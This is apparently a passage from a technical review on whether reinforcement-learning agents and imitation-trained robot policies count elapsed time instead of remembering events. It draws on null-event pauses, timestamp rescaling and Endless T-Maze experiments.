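Learning to store a cue is difficult partly because of credit assignment, working out which earlier steps deserve credit for a later reward. Recurrent networks normally learn through backpropagation through time, which traces each error back through the network's computation at earlier steps and adjusts the network to reduce the error. This takes a lot of computer memory for long episodes, so most researchers cut the sequence into chunks and trace errors only within each one. If the cue and the decision are in different chunks, the error at the decision never reaches the step where the network should have stored the cue.

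Stepleton and colleagues measured the effect on sequences of 100 to 110 symbols, which the network had to classify by the identity and order of two or three marker symbols. They ran 3,000 experiments with randomly chosen settings for each combination of task and network type. Some LSTMs solved the tasks, but only when the chunks were long enough. The tasks were ordinary classification rather than reinforcement learning.

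Stepleton and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments show that long chunks aren't always enough. With 280 steps in limbo, the LSTM agent failed to master the T-maze reliably even when errors could travel back 300 steps. It did well with 140 steps in limbo. In another task, Cued Catch, the agent first learns which of two blocks each symbol stands for and then catches blocks for 100 rounds of seven steps. Agents normally learn this gradually, since the early rounds reward them for remembering the symbols for just a few steps. The LSTM agent failed when rewards were withheld for the first 40 rounds, or 280 steps, but performed well when they were withheld for only the first five rounds.

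*Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* found a similar difficulty in imitation learning with small, discrete memories. On bsuite's memory task, none of the 32 runs that required holding two or three bits for 100 steps met the success criterion. On a robot task with camera images, ordinary training succeeded in none of eight held-out runs. Also training the memory to predict the demonstrator's future behaviour raised this to six of eight, with the same memory capacity. The memory was therefore large enough, but ordinary training rarely taught the policy to keep the information in it.

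Using a clock can avoid much of this difficulty. If the observation includes the step number, the agent has it when it makes the decision and only has to learn which action goes with which number. It doesn't need to learn what to store or wait for an error signal to travel back to the cue. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, remark that an agent with access to the time can learn a policy that ignores the environment's state, and that such policies can be easier to learn. If every episode starts the same way and nothing in the environment is random, such a policy can even be optimal.

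A reinforcement-learning agent would therefore plausibly learn to rely on elapsed time when either that or a memory of events would do, but none of these experiments tested which one an agent learns when both are available. The preference for elapsed time is also likely to be weaker than in imitation learning when the agent's own movements set the pace. An untrained agent explores erratically, so elapsed time will then be a poor guide to progress early in training. This doesn't apply when the environment imposes a fixed delay.

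How hard a long delay is also depends on the network's design. In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory*, a network that could attend directly to the full history recovered the required decisions in every setting tested.

The waiting strategy in the T-maze, by contrast, itself requires credit assignment. Waiting after red helps only if the agent's choice at the junction depends on its arrival time, which is informative only if the agent waits after one cue and not the other. An agent would have to find both habits together by chance, one at each end of the corridor. A time-only policy could therefore pass the task, but training is less likely to produce it than a policy of pressing a button at the usual time.

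### When the clock is part of the task

In many tasks, an agent is right to use elapsed time. Pardo and colleagues argue that if an episode ends after a fixed number of steps, the remaining time is part of the environment's state, and agents should receive it as an input. If the limit never changes, elapsed time contains the same information as remaining time.

Their simplest example has two positions, A and B. The agent starts in A, where at each step it can stay for no reward or jump to B for a reward of 1. It can never leave B, and every further step there gives a reward of -1. In a ten-step episode, the best plan is to stay in A for nine steps and jump on the last. An agent that doesn't know the time would usually jump too early, so it does best to stay in A. J(o) is therefore 0, while J(o, t) and J(h) are both 1. Remembering events adds nothing beyond knowing the time, but relying on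 the time is not a shortcut here, because the task is to choose the right time to jump.

In a more realistic example, the agent is stuck behind a queue of cars and has to reach an exit nine places ahead. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving it forward. Overtaking has an 80% chance, but carries a 10% risk of a collision. Pardo and colleagues found that an agent that could see the remaining time learned to adjust its risk-taking to the time and distance left. Without that information, agents settled on various fixed combinations of safe and dangerous moves.

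Knowing the time can help an agent learn even if its final policy doesn't need it. When episodes can end without visible cause, the agent sees different outcomes from what looks like the same situation, which can make learning unstable. Pardo and colleagues tested agents on 19 simulated control tasks and found that giving them the remaining time significantly improved performance on several. A one-legged hopping robot, for example, learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain extra distance. That makes sense if only the distance within the time limit matters, but not if the robot should keep hopping afterwards.

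Hiding the clock from every agent would therefore be a poor general rule. It also wouldn't always work, because other observations, such as how far a robot has travelled, may correlate with time, as Pardo and colleagues note.

One test of whether time is a legitimate input is whether the right action would change if more time had passed but the same events had happened. It might change if there is a deadline, and it would in a task about reproducing an interval, but not in PickXtimes. Some tasks call for both time and memory. In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent may reasonably use the time to decide whether another detour is worthwhile, but it still has to remember where it found the key. The difference J(h) − J(o, t) doesn't count this use of time as memory, because J(o, t) already includes everything the agent can gain from knowing the time.

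## What shows that trained robot policies read elapsed time?

The most direct evidence comes from Zhang and An, who altered the information about time available to trained robot policies and recorded how the policies' mistakes changed. All of these were VLA policies trained by imitation and tested in simulation, so the experiments are not direct evidence about reinforcement-learning agents or physical robots.

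### The policy and its memory

RoboMME includes policies as well as tasks. Dai and colleagues built the policies by adding memory in 14 ways to π0.5, a VLA model that acts only on the current observation. Some versions keep a written list of sub-goals, some keep pieces of past images, and others compress the past into a recurrent state. The best version, FrameSamp-Modul, succeeded in 44.5% of episodes across the 16 tasks, compared with 17.9% for π0.5 alone. The gap was wider on the two tasks that require counting repetitions, with 87% against 43% on PickXtimes and 92% against 36% on SwingXtimes.

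Dai and colleagues conclude that memory improves robot performance. The scores support that, but they don't show whether the memory helps by recording the robot's repetitions or by tracking elapsed time.

FrameSamp-Modul could use its memory either to remember events or to count time. It keeps 32 frames, spaced evenly over the episode so far. At step 310 it has one frame for every ten steps, and at step 620 one for every twenty. Each frame has a time stamp, which is its step number. The part of the network that generates movements can use all 32 frames and their stamps.

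The demonstrations also keep such a regular pace that the step number alone predicts the number of completed repetitions well. Dai and colleagues added 5% noise to the waypoints in their script so that the robot would sometimes stray and recover, but this had little effect on the pace. Zhang and An found that the standard deviation of each stage's duration was only 8–13% of the mean. Only one of the 100 PickXtimes demonstrations contained a stretch in which the robot stayed still, and it lasted 12 steps.

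The difficulty levels don't separate counting from timing either. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026), a benchmark of 90 robot tasks, compares memory benchmarks and lists RoboMME as having no controlled variation of memory difficulty. The hard episodes of PickXtimes require four or five repetitions instead of one to three, but they also take longer. A policy that counts repetitions would have to count higher than usual, and one that tracks elapsed time would have to track a longer period.

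### Pauses that the policy mistakes for work

A null event is an interval that takes time but changes nothing the task depends on. Zhang and An used three kinds. In a pause, the robot holds still. In a wrist fidget, it rolls its wrist back and forth. In an air-grasp, it reaches down, closes its gripper on nothing and returns to where it started. They usually inserted two events per episode, after steps 48 and 160. Pauses and fidgets lasted 100 steps, or five seconds, unless stated otherwise.

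Each event had a visible and a hidden condition. In the visible condition, its frames could enter memory like any others, and the time stamps kept advancing. In the hidden condition, the robot paused or moved exactly as before, but the frames stayed out of memory and the time stamps didn't advance. If the physical interruption caused the failures, hiding it from memory shouldn't reduce them.

Each condition used the same 50 episodes, with the same starting conditions and the same random noise in the policy. The simulation still wasn't perfectly repeatable. Two runs of one condition gave 24 and 16 successes, so Zhang and An are cautious about differences of fewer than about ten episodes. Most of the effects below are much larger.

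| Null events | PickXtimes, visible | PickXtimes, hidden | SwingXtimes, visible | SwingXtimes, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | – | 44 | – |
| Two 0.5-second pauses | 43 | – | 45 | – |
| Two 1.5-second pauses | 24 | – | 21 | – |
| Two 5-second pauses | 16 | 45 | 10 | 47 |
| Two 15-second pauses | 16 | 44 | 12 | 46 |
| Two wrist fidgets | 16 | 46 | 10 | 45 |
| Two air-grasps | – | – | 23 | 47 |
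| Many short stops at random times | 20 | 46 | 17 | 45 |

These are successes out of 50 for FrameSamp-Modul. (The table leaves out air-grasps on PickXtimes because the returning gripper often picked up the cube again, so the event did change something.)

Five-second pauses lowered success about as much on SwingXtimes as on PickXtimes, and hiding the pauses from memory restored it on both tasks. Nearly all of the failures were early stops, in which the robot pressed the button before finishing its repetitions. Zhang and An call this error "phantom progress". In the 69 episodes that required at least two repetitions, the policy succeeded 61 times without pauses and never with them.

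To test whether a pause simply triggers a habit of pressing the button, one experiment inserted a single pause at different times in PickXtimes. A pause at step 48 did no harm in any of the 16 episodes that required one repetition, but the policy succeeded in only 2 of the 34 that required more. After a pause at step 300, it succeeded in 25 of 26 episodes with one or two repetitions, but in only 1 of 24 with three or more. A pause was harmful only if the robot still had to decide whether to continue, which fits an overestimate of progress better than a habit.

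Ordinary testing would probably never reveal the problem, because pauses cause the failure and the policies don't pause on their own. In 850 runs without inserted events, the arm was never still for more than two consecutive steps.

The hidden condition shows that the failures depend on what enters memory, but not that the clock is responsible, because hiding an event removes both its frames and the time it took. Zhang and An therefore also changed the clock on its own.

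### Changing only the time stamps

In this test, the robot works without interruption, but every time stamp in its memory is multiplied by a constant. With a factor of 1.5, a frame from step 200 is stamped 300. The images, their number, and their order stay the same, so a policy that judged its progress from the images alone would be unaffected.

The type of error depended on how the timestamps were scaled. When they were multiplied by 1.5, successes on PickXtimes fell from 47 to 18, and all 32 failures were early presses. When they were multiplied by 0.5, successes fell to 24, and 23 of the 26 failures involved extra repetitions. Even a factor of 1.1 reduced successes to 38, with 12 early presses, though a factor of 0.75 did not reduce them.

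The results on SwingXtimes were less clear. Halving the stamps reduced successes from 44 to 20, again mostly because the policy made extra repetitions. Multiplying them by 1.5 reduced successes only to 37, which could be noise, although the policy pressed early in all 13 failures.

Large stamps might also disrupt a policy simply because they were rare in training, but this can't explain the effect of halving the stamps, which keeps them within the training range. Zhang and An also tested a stuck clock. Once memory was full, they gave its 32 frames the stamps those frames would have had at one fixed step, however long the robot had been working. The policy had been trained on this pattern of stamps, but the clock no longer advanced.

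A repetition in PickXtimes takes about 139 steps, so a clock stuck at step 150 indicates slightly more than one repetition. With the clock stuck there, the policy succeeded in all 16 episodes that required one repetition and kept going too long in all 24 that required three or more. With the clock stuck at step 600, or just over four repetitions, it pressed too early in all 18 episodes that required three or four. These results are probably the clearest evidence that the policy uses the stamps to decide when to stop.

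But the stamps explained only part of the effect. A pause adds both frames and duration to memory, and Zhang and An separated the two. In every case below, the robot paused twice, for five seconds each time.

| What memory receives from the pauses | PickXtimes | SwingXtimes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames and elapsed time | 16 | 10 |
| Elapsed time only | 17 | 28 |
| Frames only | 25 | 27 |
| Neither | 45 | 47 |

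On PickXtimes, adding the time without the frames hurt performance as much as an ordinary pause. On SwingXtimes, adding only the time or only the frames hurt performance, but less than a pause did. The "frames only" results are harder to interpret because this condition gives many frames the same time stamp, which never happens in training. Still, they suggested that removing the time stamps might not be enough to solve the problem.

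### Does the policy measure the pause or count it?

The policy might be treating the two pauses together as one extra repetition, whether they lasted five seconds or fifteen, rather than using their length. With five-second pauses on PickXtimes, this explanation and the elapsed-time explanation predict almost the same behaviour, because the pauses add 200 steps and a repetition takes about 140.

Pauses of 15 seconds add 600 steps in total. In undisturbed episodes, the policy usually presses at step 279 for one repetition and at step 852 for five. A robot that finishes its first repetition after 279 steps of work and 600 of waiting is at step 879, already past the usual time for five. A policy that measures duration should therefore press after its first repetition, whatever number the instruction gives. A policy that counts the pauses as one repetition should stop one short, for example after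 four of five.

Zhang and An ran this test on Clock, a policy they had trained themselves with the same kind of memory as FrameSamp-Modul. Their planned comparison of button-press timings gave a mixed result. The policy can't press during a pause, so with pauses this long the two explanations predict similar timings. The number of completed repetitions was more informative. In episodes that required at least three repetitions, 34 of 36 early presses came after only one or none.

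They had chosen this measure after seeing the data, which made it weaker evidence, so they fixed it as the criterion in advance and repeated the test on new episodes. This time all 29 early presses came after one repetition, so the policy was measuring how long the pauses lasted.

### Removing the time stamps

The obvious way to stop a policy from misusing its time stamps is to remove them. Zhang and An trained a second policy, NoClock, with the same data and recipe as Clock but without time encoding. Without null events, NoClock counted about as well as Clock, with 42 successes on PickXtimes and 47 on SwingXtimes, against 41 and 48 for Clock. As expected, multiplying the stamps by 1.5 didn't hurt NoClock.

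But five-second pauses still reduced NoClock's success to 21 and 14. Hiding them restored it to 44 and 46. (Clock recovered less fully on SwingXtimes, from 10 to 38, and Zhang and An couldn't explain why.)

Pauses still affect NoClock because its memory consists of 32 frames spaced evenly over the episode. If the robot has worked for 450 steps and paused for 200, the pauses make up almost a third of the episode and fill about 10 of those frames. NoClock doesn't receive the step number, but it can detect that much of its memory shows nothing happening.

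Those slots might cause trouble in at least two other ways. The policy could be reacting to something specific in the pause images, or it could lack the working frames they displaced. Zhang and An tested both possibilities on PickXtimes. When they replaced every pause frame with a copy of the last frame before the first pause, success stayed low, at 17. They also ran episodes without pauses but kept only the working frames that would have remained after a pause, repeating them to fill the empty slots. Success was 38, not significantly different from normal. So neither the particular images nor the loss of working frames seems to explain the failure.

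Adding uneventful frames to memory reduced NoClock's success even when the robot never paused. NoClock succeeded in 45 PickXtimes episodes with two such frames in the 32 slots, 37 with six, and 24 with twelve. The last result is close to the 21 successes with real pauses.

It isn't clear that NoClock measures elapsed time, and it seems safer to say that it mistakes uneventful frames for progress. When SwingXtimes required three swings and the pauses lasted five seconds, 19 of Clock's 21 early presses came after one swing, while all 14 of NoClock's came after two. NoClock also seemed to count a single pause as about one repetition. With 15-second pauses, its early presses were split between one and two repetitions, which was inconclusive under the rule fixed in advance. A linear decoder could recover elapsed time from NoClock's memory fairly accurately, but, as with the simulated rodent test,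 this doesn't show that NoClock's behaviour depends on that information.

The comparison between Clock and NoClock rests on few training runs. Retraining Clock with the same settings changed its number of successful episodes on PickXtimes without null events by up to 12, so small differences between separately trained policies mean little. The main results held when Zhang and An retrained both policies with a second random seed. They had written down five predictions for that run, and all five were correct. Pauses reduced the new NoClock's successful episodes from 39 to 24 on PickXtimes and from 47 to 15 on SwingXtimes.

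### Memories that don't sample by time

Zhang and An concluded that the underlying problem is the memory index, the rule that decides when a new item enters memory. Sampling frames evenly in time guarantees any long interval a share of the memory, even if nothing happens during it. If they are right, other rules should be vulnerable to different events. Zhang and An could check this using RoboMME's existing policies, without further training.

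| Policy | When something enters memory | PickXtimes, pauses | PickXtimes, fidgets | SwingXtimes, pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrameSamp-Modul | at even time intervals | 47 → 16 | 47 → 16 | 44 → 12 |
| FrameSamp-Expert | at even time intervals | 44 → 14 | 44 → 17 | 49 → 11 |
| FrameSamp-Context | at even time intervals | 33 → 11 | 33 → 20 | 43 → 10 |
| TokenDrop-Modul | when part of the image changes | 39 → 30 | 39 → 21 | 45 → 27 |
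| MemER-style keyframes | at a new sub-goal | 38 → 39 | 38 → 38 | 24 → 23 |
| Text sub-goals | at a new sub-goal | 46 → 48 | 46 → 47 | 1 → 2 |
| SimpleMemVLA | twice a second | 50 → 47 | 50 → 38 | 48 → 36 |
| LTM-π | at every step | 50 → 7 | 50 → 15 | 50 → 9 |

Each pair of numbers gives successes without and then with two null events. Pauses lasted 15 seconds for the first six policies and five seconds for the last two. For SimpleMemVLA, the first number comes from episodes in which the same events were hidden.

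The three FrameSamp policies use the same memory but connect it to the rest of the network in different ways, and all three failed badly. TokenDrop keeps the parts of images that have changed, so it stores little while the robot is motionless. Pauses hurt TokenDrop less than fidgets, which change the image without achieving anything. Neither pauses nor fidgets affected the two policies that record sub-goals.

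This pattern would be expected if the index matters, but the policies also differ in other ways. The sub-goal policies depend on a separate vision-language model trained on labelled sub-goals. They also count inconsistently. Dai and colleagues had already found that a policy with text sub-goals succeeded in 95% of PickXtimes episodes but only 5% of SwingXtimes episodes. In Zhang and An's test, the text policy completed only one of 50 SwingXtimes episodes without any pauses, so the lack of an effect from pauses there is uninformative. A null event can also affect the MemER-style policy. A version of the air-grasp that ended in a different pose reduced its success on PickXtimes from 38 to 27.

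SimpleMemVLA and LTM-π, both from other groups, fit the explanation less well. SimpleMemVLA keeps a one-minute window of frames, at two per second. The frames' written time stamps always run from 0.2 to 59.2 seconds, so the policy can judge elapsed time only from how much of the window contains real frames instead of padding. Zhang and An predicted that pauses would make it fail at least five more episodes on PickXtimes, but it failed three more. On SwingXtimes, it failed twelve more. Stretching the recorded history by half caused six early presses on PickXtimes, all in episodes that required five repetitions. The stretched history also filled more of the window than any normal PickXtimes episode does, so the early presses may be partly due to the unfamiliar input.

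LTM-π stores a description of the change between each pair of consecutive frames. Pauses reduced its success on PickXtimes from 50 to 7, mostly because of early presses. Zhang and An had expected pauses to do little harm, since a motionless robot produces almost no change. The policy apparently treats each new description as a sign of progress, even if it records that nothing moved. On SwingXtimes, hidden pauses also reduced success, to 31, because the robot made too many swings. Zhang and An found no explanation for this.

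These two policies come closest to providing evidence from outside the RoboMME family, but Zhang and An ran the tests themselves and analysed both policies in less depth. No other group appears to have published a replication or a reply yet.

A pause can lower a policy's success even when the policy isn't counting time. In RouteStick, another RoboMME task, the robot watches a video of a route around some sticks and must then reproduce it. A visible 15-second pause reduced FrameSamp-Modul's success from 33 to 7, but rescaling the time stamps had almost no effect. The video shares the 32 memory slots with the robot's own frames, and the pause cut the video's share from about 24 slots to 10. When Zhang and An reserved the video's usual number of slots, success recovered to 32 despite the pause, so the robot had been failing because it had lost much of the video.

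### Inferring a number of blinks from the length of a cue

Zhang and An looked for the same shortcut in MIKASA-Robo, a benchmark of 32 tabletop tasks in four memory categories. *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (2025) introduced it mainly for reinforcement learning. Zhang and An trained a policy on it by imitation, with a FrameSamp memory of 64 slots.

In BlinkCount, a light blinks between one and five times, and the robot then presses a button that many times and submits its answer. In the demonstrations, the cue ends after 12–18 steps for one blink, 20–23 for two, 25–31 for three, 32–38 for four and 39–47 for five. These ranges don't overlap, so a policy could infer the number of blinks from the length of the cue without detecting the blinks themselves.

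The policy seems to have done roughly that. It succeeded in 24 of 50 episodes, and in 23 when the experimenters hid the light but kept the normal timing. When they made every cue last 50 steps, success fell to 6 even though the light was visible. The policy succeeded in 5 of the 9 episodes with five blinks, whose normal cue length is closest to 50 steps, and in 1 of the other 41.

Multiplying the time stamps by 1.5 also led to too many presses, as expected if the policy read the cue's length from the stamps. Zhang and An predicted that speeding up the stamps only after the cue had ended would make the policy submit too early, and that slowing them down would cause extra presses. Instead, speeding them up caused extra presses, and slowing them down had no clear effect. How the policy handles time after the cue therefore remains unexplained.

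The policy's low success rate is a more serious limitation. Before the experiment, Zhang and An had decided to interpret the results only if the policy succeeded in at least 60% of episodes, but it succeeded in 48%. They planned to train another policy on cues whose length didn't reveal the number of blinks, but never did. The study is therefore exploratory. It suggests how a policy that counts poorly gets some answers right, and a policy that had mastered the task might work differently.

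The same model did learn TimedTransfer, where the robot has to move an object while a timer light is in the right range. It succeeded in all 50 episodes at normal clock speed, but in none when the stamps ran at half speed or 1.5 times normal speed. It always moved too late with the slow clock and too early with the fast one. Using the clock is legitimate in this task, so the result confirms that rescaling the stamps detects clock use when a policy is certainly relying on it.

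### Training with pauses

The demonstrations contain almost no pauses, so an obvious fix is to add some. Zhang and An inserted one to three artificial pauses into the memory for 80% of training samples. They repeated a frame for 20 to 600 steps and let the time stamps advance, as they would in a real pause. They trained this policy on a different computer, so they also retrained Clock there for comparison.

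| Policy | PickXtimes, no event | PickXtimes, pauses | SwingXtimes, no event | SwingXtimes, pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock, retrained | 32 | 16 | 46 | 11 |
| Clock, trained with pauses | 24 | 25 | 19 | 10 |
| Clock, trained with fewer and shorter pauses | 39 | 19 | 48 | 12 |

After this training, pauses no longer hurt the policy on PickXtimes, but only because it had become worse at the task without them. In separate PickXtimes episodes without pauses, it succeeded 17 times, compared with 45 for the retrained Clock. It still handled single repetitions well, so it could still move the cube but had lost the ability to count. On SwingXtimes it was also worse without pauses, and no better with them.

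Zhang and An hadn't predicted the loss. In hindsight, they suggest that the policy had relied on the clock to count. Speeding up the stamps no longer affected the policy trained with pauses, so it had apparently stopped using the stamps without learning a good substitute. This would fit the earlier argument that a memory of events is harder to learn than a clock.

The training may also have made counting harder. It added an average of about 270 pause steps per sample, which took up memory slots that would otherwise have shown the robot working. A weaker version, with pauses in 30% of samples and none longer than 100 steps, preserved counting on SwingXtimes but not fully on PickXtimes, and it gave no protection on either task. These two recipes failed in one training run each, which doesn't rule out a better one.

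Adding fidgets to real demonstrations would be even harder. Repeating a frame accurately shows a pause, but no equally simple edit creates a fidget. Playing a few seconds of the recording backwards and then forwards makes the arm move away and return, but it also moves any object the arm was carrying. In memory this looks like a real repetition, while the training signal treats it as if nothing happened.

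### Recording events instead of time

The other repair changes what enters memory. Zhang and An wrote a detector that looks for stretches in which the robot returns to an earlier pose without having made or broken contact with anything, and the rest of the scene is unchanged. It reduces each such stretch to a single frame, shortens long periods of stillness, and renumbers the remaining frames. An air-grasp that lasted several seconds then adds about as much to the memory and the frame count as a single step.

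They applied this event index to Clock without retraining it.

| Null events | PickXtimes, time index | PickXtimes, event index | SwingXtimes, time index | SwingXtimes, event index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 36 | 48 | 48 |
| Two 5-second pauses | 17 | 34 | 10 | 30 |
| Two wrist fidgets | 16 | 33 | – | – |
| Two air-grasps | – | – | 13 | 43 |

It recovered between about half and six-sevenths of the lost successes, depending on the task and event. On new episodes with pauses, success rose from 10 to 36 on PickXtimes and from 14 to 32 on SwingXtimes. The network was unchanged, so these gains are good evidence that it can count reasonably well when its memory leaves out uneventful stretches.

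The event index is much less convincing as a practical solution. Its detector relies on the simulator for an exact outline of the robot and a noise-free measurement of the force on its arm. As Zhang and An acknowledge, the detector's definition of a null event also closely matches the events they chose to insert. If the robot only pauses, a simpler rule that drops unchanged frames works at least as well. On PickXtimes with 15-second pauses, that rule raised FrameSamp-Modul to 42 successes, compared with 34 for the event index, but it did not help with fidgets.

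The event index helped little with many short, random stops, which are probably closer to what a slow planner or a safety system would cause. FrameSamp-Modul's success rose from 20 to 27 on PickXtimes and from 17 to 24 on SwingXtimes, but neither gain was statistically significant. The detector always keeps the first five frames of a stop and the frames in which the arm is slowing down, and these accumulate over many stops.

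The detector can also remove steps in which the robot made progress. In PickXtimes, the robot puts the cube down, lifts its arm and comes back down to pick it up again. Its pose and the scene are then the same as a moment before, although it has moved on to the next repetition. When Zhang and An ran the detector on the PickXtimes demonstrations, 116 of the 191 loops it removed included a change of sub-goal. On three runs of 50 new episodes without null events, such removals reduced FrameSamp-Modul's successes from 139 to 120 out of 150. The policy sometimes performed an extra repetition, which it had never done with its original memory.

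### How far this applies to real robots

Demonstrations by people can have the same regular pace that makes the clock useful in scripted ones. Zhang and An examined two datasets of people controlling real robots by hand. In demonstrations with three repetitions, the step number alone predicted the number of completed repetitions with 92% and 93% accuracy, close to the 94% for similar PickXtimes demonstrations. Accuracy was lower in more varied data, at 62% for one collection of three tasks and 75% for another dataset. Some of these public datasets may have had idle frames removed, which would make the pace look steadier than it was.

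A policy trained on such data could therefore learn to rely on elapsed time, but nobody seems to have tested whether one does. In one of Dai and colleagues' tasks on a physical robot, the robot had to move a given number of fruits from a basket to a bin while a person sometimes removed fruits from the bin or added new ones. The policy with written sub-goals succeeded in 9 of 10 trials, FrameSamp-Modul in 6 and π0.5 without memory in 2. The interference prevented the robot from relying on the current image alone, but Dai and colleagues didn't pause the robot or change its clock, so we can't tell from these trials whether FrameSamp-Modul was counting fruits or using the time.

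## What happens to reinforcement-learning agents when the delay stops being predictable?

In the previous section, Zhang and An tested robot policies trained by imitation by changing the clock after training. Shchendrigin and colleagues instead varied the training task, using reinforcement learning to train agents in chains of T-mazes with either fixed or variable delays. Two memory designs that did well with fixed delays failed almost completely when the delays varied. An agent that counted steps might also fail in this way, but the detailed scores point to other explanations.

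### Chains of corridors

In the Endless T-Maze, each corridor starts with a cue for "left" or "right", which disappears after the first step. When the agent turns at the junction, it enters another corridor with a new cue, and the old one becomes useless. The agent therefore has to remember each cue until the junction and then replace it with the next. The reward is +1 for a correct turn, −1 for a wrong one, and −0.01 for every step. Apart from the cue, the agent observes only its "normalised position" in the corridor, a number between 0 and 1.

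The chains had one, three, five or ten corridors. The length was set to 5 or 10. In the fixed regime, every corridor had exactly that length, while in the uniform regime, lengths were drawn at random up to that maximum. An episode counted as a success only if the agent completed the whole chain correctly.

All the agents learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, but they differed in their memory:

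- The LSTM agent has a recurrent network with a learned forget gate.
- GTrXL (Gated Transformer-XL) is a transformer that can look back at stored internal states from earlier steps.
- FFM (Fast and Forgetful Memory) stores the past as a set of traces that fade exponentially.
- SHM (Stable Hadamard Memory) keeps a matrix of stored information and learns which parts to strengthen or weaken.
- The MLP agent is a feedforward network without any memory.

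Shchendrigin and colleagues report averages over ten training runs, with 100 test episodes for each. The table gives the success rates for a length of 10, with the same settings in training and testing. The last column, added for comparison, is the calculated success rate of an agent that always turns at the right moment but picks the direction by tossing a coin.

| Corridors | Lengths | LSTM | FFM | SHM | GTrXL | MLP | Coin toss |
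|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fixed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | uniform | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 3 | fixed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 3 | uniform | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 5 | fixed | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 5 | uniform | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 10 | fixed | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
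| 10 | uniform | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The contrast is largest with three corridors, where FFM fell from 1.00 with fixed lengths to 0.00 with uniformly sampled ones and SHM fell from 0.93 to 0.06, while the LSTM agent barely changed. Shchendrigin and colleagues conclude that FFM and SHM can rewrite their memories only in predictable settings. They suggest that the LSTM agent does better because its forget gate can adapt to the situation. They don't claim that any of the agents count steps.

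Shchendrigin and colleagues changed their overall ranking between the January 2026 preprint and the later version in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*, although the results table stayed the same. The preprint put SHM third and GTrXL fourth, while the journal version and their three-page abstract at the AAMAS conference in May reversed the two. The new order can't be based on the scores for matched training and test settings alone, since SHM beat GTrXL in six of the eight fixed configurations.

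Several of the reported standard errors are also too large for ten runs. The LSTM agent's success rate of 0.69 with five fixed corridors has a standard error of 0.31, but because success rates lie between 0 and 1, ten runs with that average can't have a standard error above about 0.15. The reported figures would make sense if there had been only three runs, or if they were really standard deviations. This makes the intermediate scores harder to interpret, but it doesn't affect the contrast for FFM, which had no reported spread in either regime with three corridors.

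### Why step counting alone can't explain the drop

The agents that did well with fixed lengths must have remembered the cues, because counting steps doesn't help an agent choose which way to turn. An agent that guessed would get through three corridors in one episode out of eight, and through ten in about one out of a thousand. FFM completed three fixed-length corridors every time and ten 73% of the time, though it may have used the regular timing to manage its memory.

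Variable delays weren't enough to make FFM fail either. In a single corridor whose length was drawn uniformly at random, it succeeded every time when the maximum length was 10 and 92% of the time when it was 5. SHM scored 0.91 and 0.55, respectively. (The paper's text describes both agents as perfect in all single-corridor tasks, which doesn't match its table.) But when the maximum was 10, FFM never completed a chain of three corridors, although it should have done so every time if it handled each corridor as well as it handled one alone.

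The failure therefore came from combining variable lengths with repeated rewriting. Longer retention can't be the cause, because the uniform corridors were shorter, averaging 5.5 steps compared with 10.

### Knowing when to turn

The MLP agent helps separate knowing which way to turn from knowing when to turn. With fixed lengths, it scored about as well as the coin-tossing agent. It had apparently learned to turn at the junction but was guessing the direction, as expected of an agent that can see its position but can't remember the cue.

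When corridor lengths were sampled uniformly, the agent's score in a single corridor fell to 0.26 for a maximum length of 5 and 0.24 for a maximum of 10. It still had to guess the direction, so the further drop suggests that it also often failed to turn at the right moment. Whether it could have done better depends on what "normalised position" means, and Shchendrigin and colleagues don't specify what they divide the position by.

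Suppose the agent is at the end of a four-step corridor and the maximum length is 10. If the environment divides the agent's position by the corridor's own length, the result is 1, as it is at every junction, so even an agent without memory could learn when to turn and should get about 50%. If the environment divides by the maximum length, the result is 0.4, which the agent would also see partway down a longer corridor. An agent without memory then has no reliable way to recognise the junction.

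The MLP agent's score fits the second reading better, but poor training could also explain it. The reward for a correct turn equals the penalty for a wrong one, so an agent that has to guess gains nothing on average by turning, except that it avoids further step penalties. It therefore has only a weak incentive to learn exactly when to turn.

With uniform lengths, GTrXL scored 0.57, 0.16, 0.06 and 0.01 for one, three, five and ten corridors, again very close to coin tossing. It seems to have learned when to turn but not which way, even when the lengths varied. The agent's history must therefore contain enough information to find the junction, whether or not the current observation does. An agent with memory may find it by detecting that its position has stopped changing, which a memoryless agent can't do.

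GTrXL did no better than guessing even in a single fixed corridor, so its poor scores are not evidence about variable delays. Its memory was long enough to cover the whole episode, but Shchendrigin and colleagues suggest that rare rewards made its training unstable. Strangely, it completed ten fixed corridors of length 5 in 61% of episodes but three in only 17%. Guessing would almost never get an agent through ten, so GTrXL must have learned to use the cues in at least some training runs.

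FFM scored zero in the uniform chains, which is worse than guessing. If it had only forgotten or confused the cues, it should still have completed three corridors about 13% of the time. So it also failed to turn at the right moments, or it hadn't learned a workable policy.

The position input is another reason these experiments provide little evidence about internal step counting. For an agent that walks straight ahead, position increases with every step and resets in each corridor, much like the timer t/N in bsuite's memory task. When corridor lengths are fixed, every agent can tell from its position exactly when to turn, so none needs to keep its own count.

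### Reading memory at a learned lag

An agent might store the cue but learn to retrieve it only after a particular number of steps. If every corridor is 10 steps long, the current cue is about ten steps old when the agent reaches the junction, and the previous cue is about twenty steps old, so the rule "use the cue from ten steps ago" works. If corridor lengths are drawn uniformly at random, the agent might walk down a seven-step corridor and then a three-step one. At the second junction, the same rule would retrieve the cue from the first corridor.

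This differs from the time-counting shortcut because the agent does use a remembered cue. It relies on elapsed time only to tell which cue is current. A single corridor has just one cue, so the agent can't confuse it with an older one. This would explain why FFM could cope with one uniform corridor but not with several.

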